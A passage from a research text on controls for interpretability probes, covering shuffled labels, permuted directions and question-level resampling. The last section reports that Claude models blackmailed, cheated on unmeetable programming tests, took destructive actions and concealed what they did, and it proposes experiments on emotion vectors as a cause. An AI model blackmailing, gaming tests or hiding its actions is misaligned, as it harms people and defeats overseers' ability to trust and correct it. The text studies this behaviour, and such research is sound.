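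High selectivity can also come from a probe that detects only format. For example, a probe that recognises benchmark questions by their lettered options would do very well on the real labels and no better than chance on shuffled ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore overinterprets high selectivity when it takes it to show that the activations genuinely encode the property. Shuffled labels test for memorisation, so they can't replace a text-only baseline.

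The way researchers shuffle the labels determines which explanation they test. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took activations from written reasoning and patched them into a prompt that asked for an immediate answer. They then used a probe to predict which patches would produce the right answer. Earlier work had found that activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so the probe might have recognised only position. To test this, they shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which kept each position's success rate unchanged. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, the probe's AUC averaged .836 with the real labels and was .552 with the shuffled ones. In another control, they gave every activation at a position the same random label, and the AUC was .615.

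Position therefore explains little of the probe's score. But the probe could still beat the control by recognising easier questions, because shuffling labels across questions removes any differences in difficulty from the control. Shuffling labels within each question would preserve each question's success rate and show how much of the score comes from recognising easier questions.

A shuffled control can also show that researchers assumed the wrong chance level. In one of Han and colleagues' tests, a reader of a reasoning model predicted the next wrong option with .794 accuracy. With shuffled labels it scored .426 instead of the expected one third, because models tend to discuss options in order. The gap between next option and final answer was still .332 with the higher baseline, but the control had failed by the team's own rule, so they left the result out of their main claim.

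### A direction built from permuted labels

Many probes for evaluation awareness, like the one Heidari and colleagues built, are differences between two averages rather than trained classifiers. Memorisation is not the main concern with these probes because they aren't fitted to the test labels. Noël (2026) adapted the shuffled-label control to this method in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*.

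He reanalysed directions that Manek had released for four Qwen2.5 models, each built from 204 pairs of prompts. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the activations for the two prompts in pair $i$. Noël kept the pairs but chose the sign of each difference at random:

$$d(s) = \frac{1}{204}\sum_{i=1}^{204} s_i(a_i - b_i), \qquad s_i = +1 \text{ or } -1.$$

The random signs largely cancel any component related to evaluation that the differences share. The new direction comes from the same prompts and procedure, but its labels are random.

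These directions averaged between 70% and 116% of the published scores across four models and two prompt formats. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was .190, while the permuted directions averaged .220 with one format and .203 with the other. Scores this high are possible because the published measure takes the distance of the AUC from 0.5, in either direction, at whichever layer gives the largest value, so a meaningless direction has many chances to score well. The two classes in the test data are also easy to tell apart, since one consists of multiple-choice questions and the other of real user requests. Counts of words separated them with an AUC of .993.

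Noël found that a score of 0.211 for Qwen2.5-0.5B was about two standard deviations above the permuted average with one format, but only 0.18 standard deviations above it with the other. Three of the four models passed a two-standard-deviation test with exactly one format, and the fourth passed with neither. The released code did not record which format produced the published scores. These results count against using 0.5 as the baseline for such scores. Noël does not conclude that the published directions are empty, and the results leave open whether the models represent being evaluated.

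### Questions as the unit, and rules set beforehand

A probe can produce thousands of readings from a hundred questions, but readings from one reply resemble one another. If each of $N$ readings belongs to a question with $m$ readings, and two readings from the same question have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective sample size for an average is roughly

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

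With 200 readings from each of 100 questions and a correlation of 0.5 between readings from the same question, the 20,000 readings carry only about as much information as 199 independent ones. A confidence interval calculated as if every token were independent would be about ten times too narrow.

One remedy is to bootstrap by question. The researcher draws 100 questions at random with replacement, keeps all the readings from each, and recalculates the result. They repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Han and colleagues resampled whole questions this way for their MMLU test.

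Jo's results show how much the unit of counting matters. Among readings where the nearby text contained both "walk" and "drive", the oracle chose "walk" 52 times and "drive" 20 times. But each reply contributed up to five readings. When the results were counted by reply, "walk" had a majority in 15 of 22 replies, compared with 1 of 8 unrelated prompts (p = .010). Among replies that recommended walking, "walk" had a majority in 9 of 16, and the evidence was marginal (p = .051).

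Adding test questions cannot make up for building a direction from only one pair of prompts. Noël estimated how reliably the method ranks models, on a scale from 0 to 1, and got .018 with one pair of prompts. Unlimited test questions would have raised this only to .021, but unlimited prompt pairs would have raised it to .541. These estimates come from only four models of one family, but they give another reason to use many prompt pairs, as with deception probes.

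Choices made after seeing the data can change a verdict without any new evidence. Noël had recommended ignoring the first and last layers because this seemed to improve the results. When he tested the rule on new prompts, its estimated effect on reliability ranged from −.283 to +.244, and he withdrew it. In another analysis, he checked whether the relation between score and model size had the same sign in both halves of the test data for each prompt pair. Agreement was .700, below his threshold of .75. He then kept only the quarter of prompt pairs with the strongest relations and raised the threshold to .90, and the verdict reversed. He reports this change as a mistake and bases his conclusion on a different measure, with its original threshold.

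Researchers should fix the layer, position, prompt format, exclusions, threshold and minimum effect before they look at the test results. To use the best of several layers, they can choose it on separate questions, or also pick the best layer for each permuted direction. Han and colleagues fixed two layers for their MMLU test and used 97.5% intervals to allow for having two chances at a positive result. Their written rules are not public, so outsiders cannot check when they were written. A public, dated plan would be stronger evidence that the rules came before the results.

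### A disputed case: emotion readings in Claude models

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has internal representations of emotions that influence its behavior. The researchers had the model write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, then used its activations on those stories to build a vector for each emotion. Anthropic calls the resulting states "functional emotions" and does not claim that the model feels anything.

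Some of the evidence comes from prompts in which a user says how much Tylenol they have taken and asks for advice. As the stated dose rises towards a fatal one, the "afraid" vector becomes more active just before the reply and the "calm" vector becomes less active. Only the number changes, so emotional vocabulary cannot explain the difference. Steering experiments provide evidence that the model uses these representations. In a set of test scenarios, an early version of the model blackmailed someone in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector raised that rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. The same vectors had similar effects on how often the model cheated on programming tasks whose requirements it could not meet.

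Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that the vectors may instead track the model's representation of the situation, such as how many options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. People describe situations with few options in the language of desperation, so a vector built from desperate characters would pick up part of that representation. Steering could then work because the vector overlaps with the representation that drives the behaviour.

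The Tylenol result fits both the emotion account and the situation account, because a larger dose is both more frightening and more dangerous. Both sides also cite the finding that steering with "desperate" increased cheating even when the model's writing stayed composed. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the vector can influence behaviour without showing in the text. Peiris replies that real desperation should have produced visibly desperate behaviour. That reply is weak, since a state can affect a choice without affecting the tone. Her stronger evidence comes from a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which vectors for positive emotions increased destructive actions and vectors for negative ones reduced them, while desperation rose before cheating. Peiris says that the emotion account can fit these results only by giving each emotion its own effect, which makes the account hard to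 refute. But the situation account is just as flexible until someone specifies in advance which features of a situation matter.

A text-matched test would vary the emotion and the situation separately. The model would always process the same forced sentence during a programming task, "I will run the tests again and read the output." The system prompt before it would say either that two attempts remain or that attempts are unlimited, and would describe the assistant as either calm or desperate whatever happens. If the "desperate" vector tracks the assistant's emotion, its reading on the forced sentence should be low for the calm assistant even with two attempts left. If it tracks the situation, the reading should depend mainly on the number of attempts. Another condition would use "desperate" to describe a previous programmer. If the reading rose as much as it did when the word described the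 assistant, that would suggest the vector reflects the word itself or someone else's emotion.

A forced-prefix test can add behaviour. After several failed attempts, the researcher would open the model's reasoning with one sentence about emotion and one about the situation, followed by the same closing words in every condition. The model would then continue freely. The accounts disagree about the two combinations in which emotion and situation conflict:

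| Forced opening | If emotion drives the behaviour | If the situation drives it |
|---|---|---|
| "I feel calm. No honest solution remains." | Low "desperate" reading, little cheating | High reading, frequent cheating |
| "I feel desperate. An honest solution remains." | High reading, frequent cheating | Low reading apart from an echo, little cheating |

The openings should be about equally likely under the model, and the replay and neutral conditions are necessary for the reasons given earlier. If cheating changes with the emotion sentence while the situation sentence stays the same, that is evidence against the strict situation account. If cheating still varies with the situation when the "desperate" vector's readings are equal, that vector cannot fully explain the cheating. If both happen, researchers should report both effects with their intervals rather than choose one account.

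The forced sentences might still influence cheating by a route the vectors don't measure. Patching between the two "I feel calm" conditions would test this, since only the situation differs. The researcher would split the difference in activations into the part that lies along the 171 emotion vectors and the part perpendicular to all of them, then add each part separately while keeping the text fixed. Adding the first part should change the rate of cheating if the emotion account is right, and adding the second should change it if the situation account is right. The second part is likely to be larger, so the researcher would need to compare the effect of each part with that of an equally large change that has no relevant content.

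Peiris also proposes testing the emotion vectors on episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it was doing. Anthropic's published analysis of those episodes used other methods. If those methods detected concealment while the emotion readings stayed flat, Peiris would conclude that emotion vectors miss an important kind of misbehaviour. Flat readings would be a null result, so they would need a positive control from the same transcripts, such as a passage where an emotion is plain and the vectors respond.

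Even if a vector passed every control above, that would not settle whether "emotion" is the right word. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that a consistent fear vector looks more like a learned concept, because human emotions vary in their patterns of brain activity and reorganise how people think, for example by narrowing attention.

Anthropic has not released Claude's weights, so outsiders cannot run these tests on it. They could start with open models, though the result might not carry over to Claude. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) studies emotion vectors in open models.
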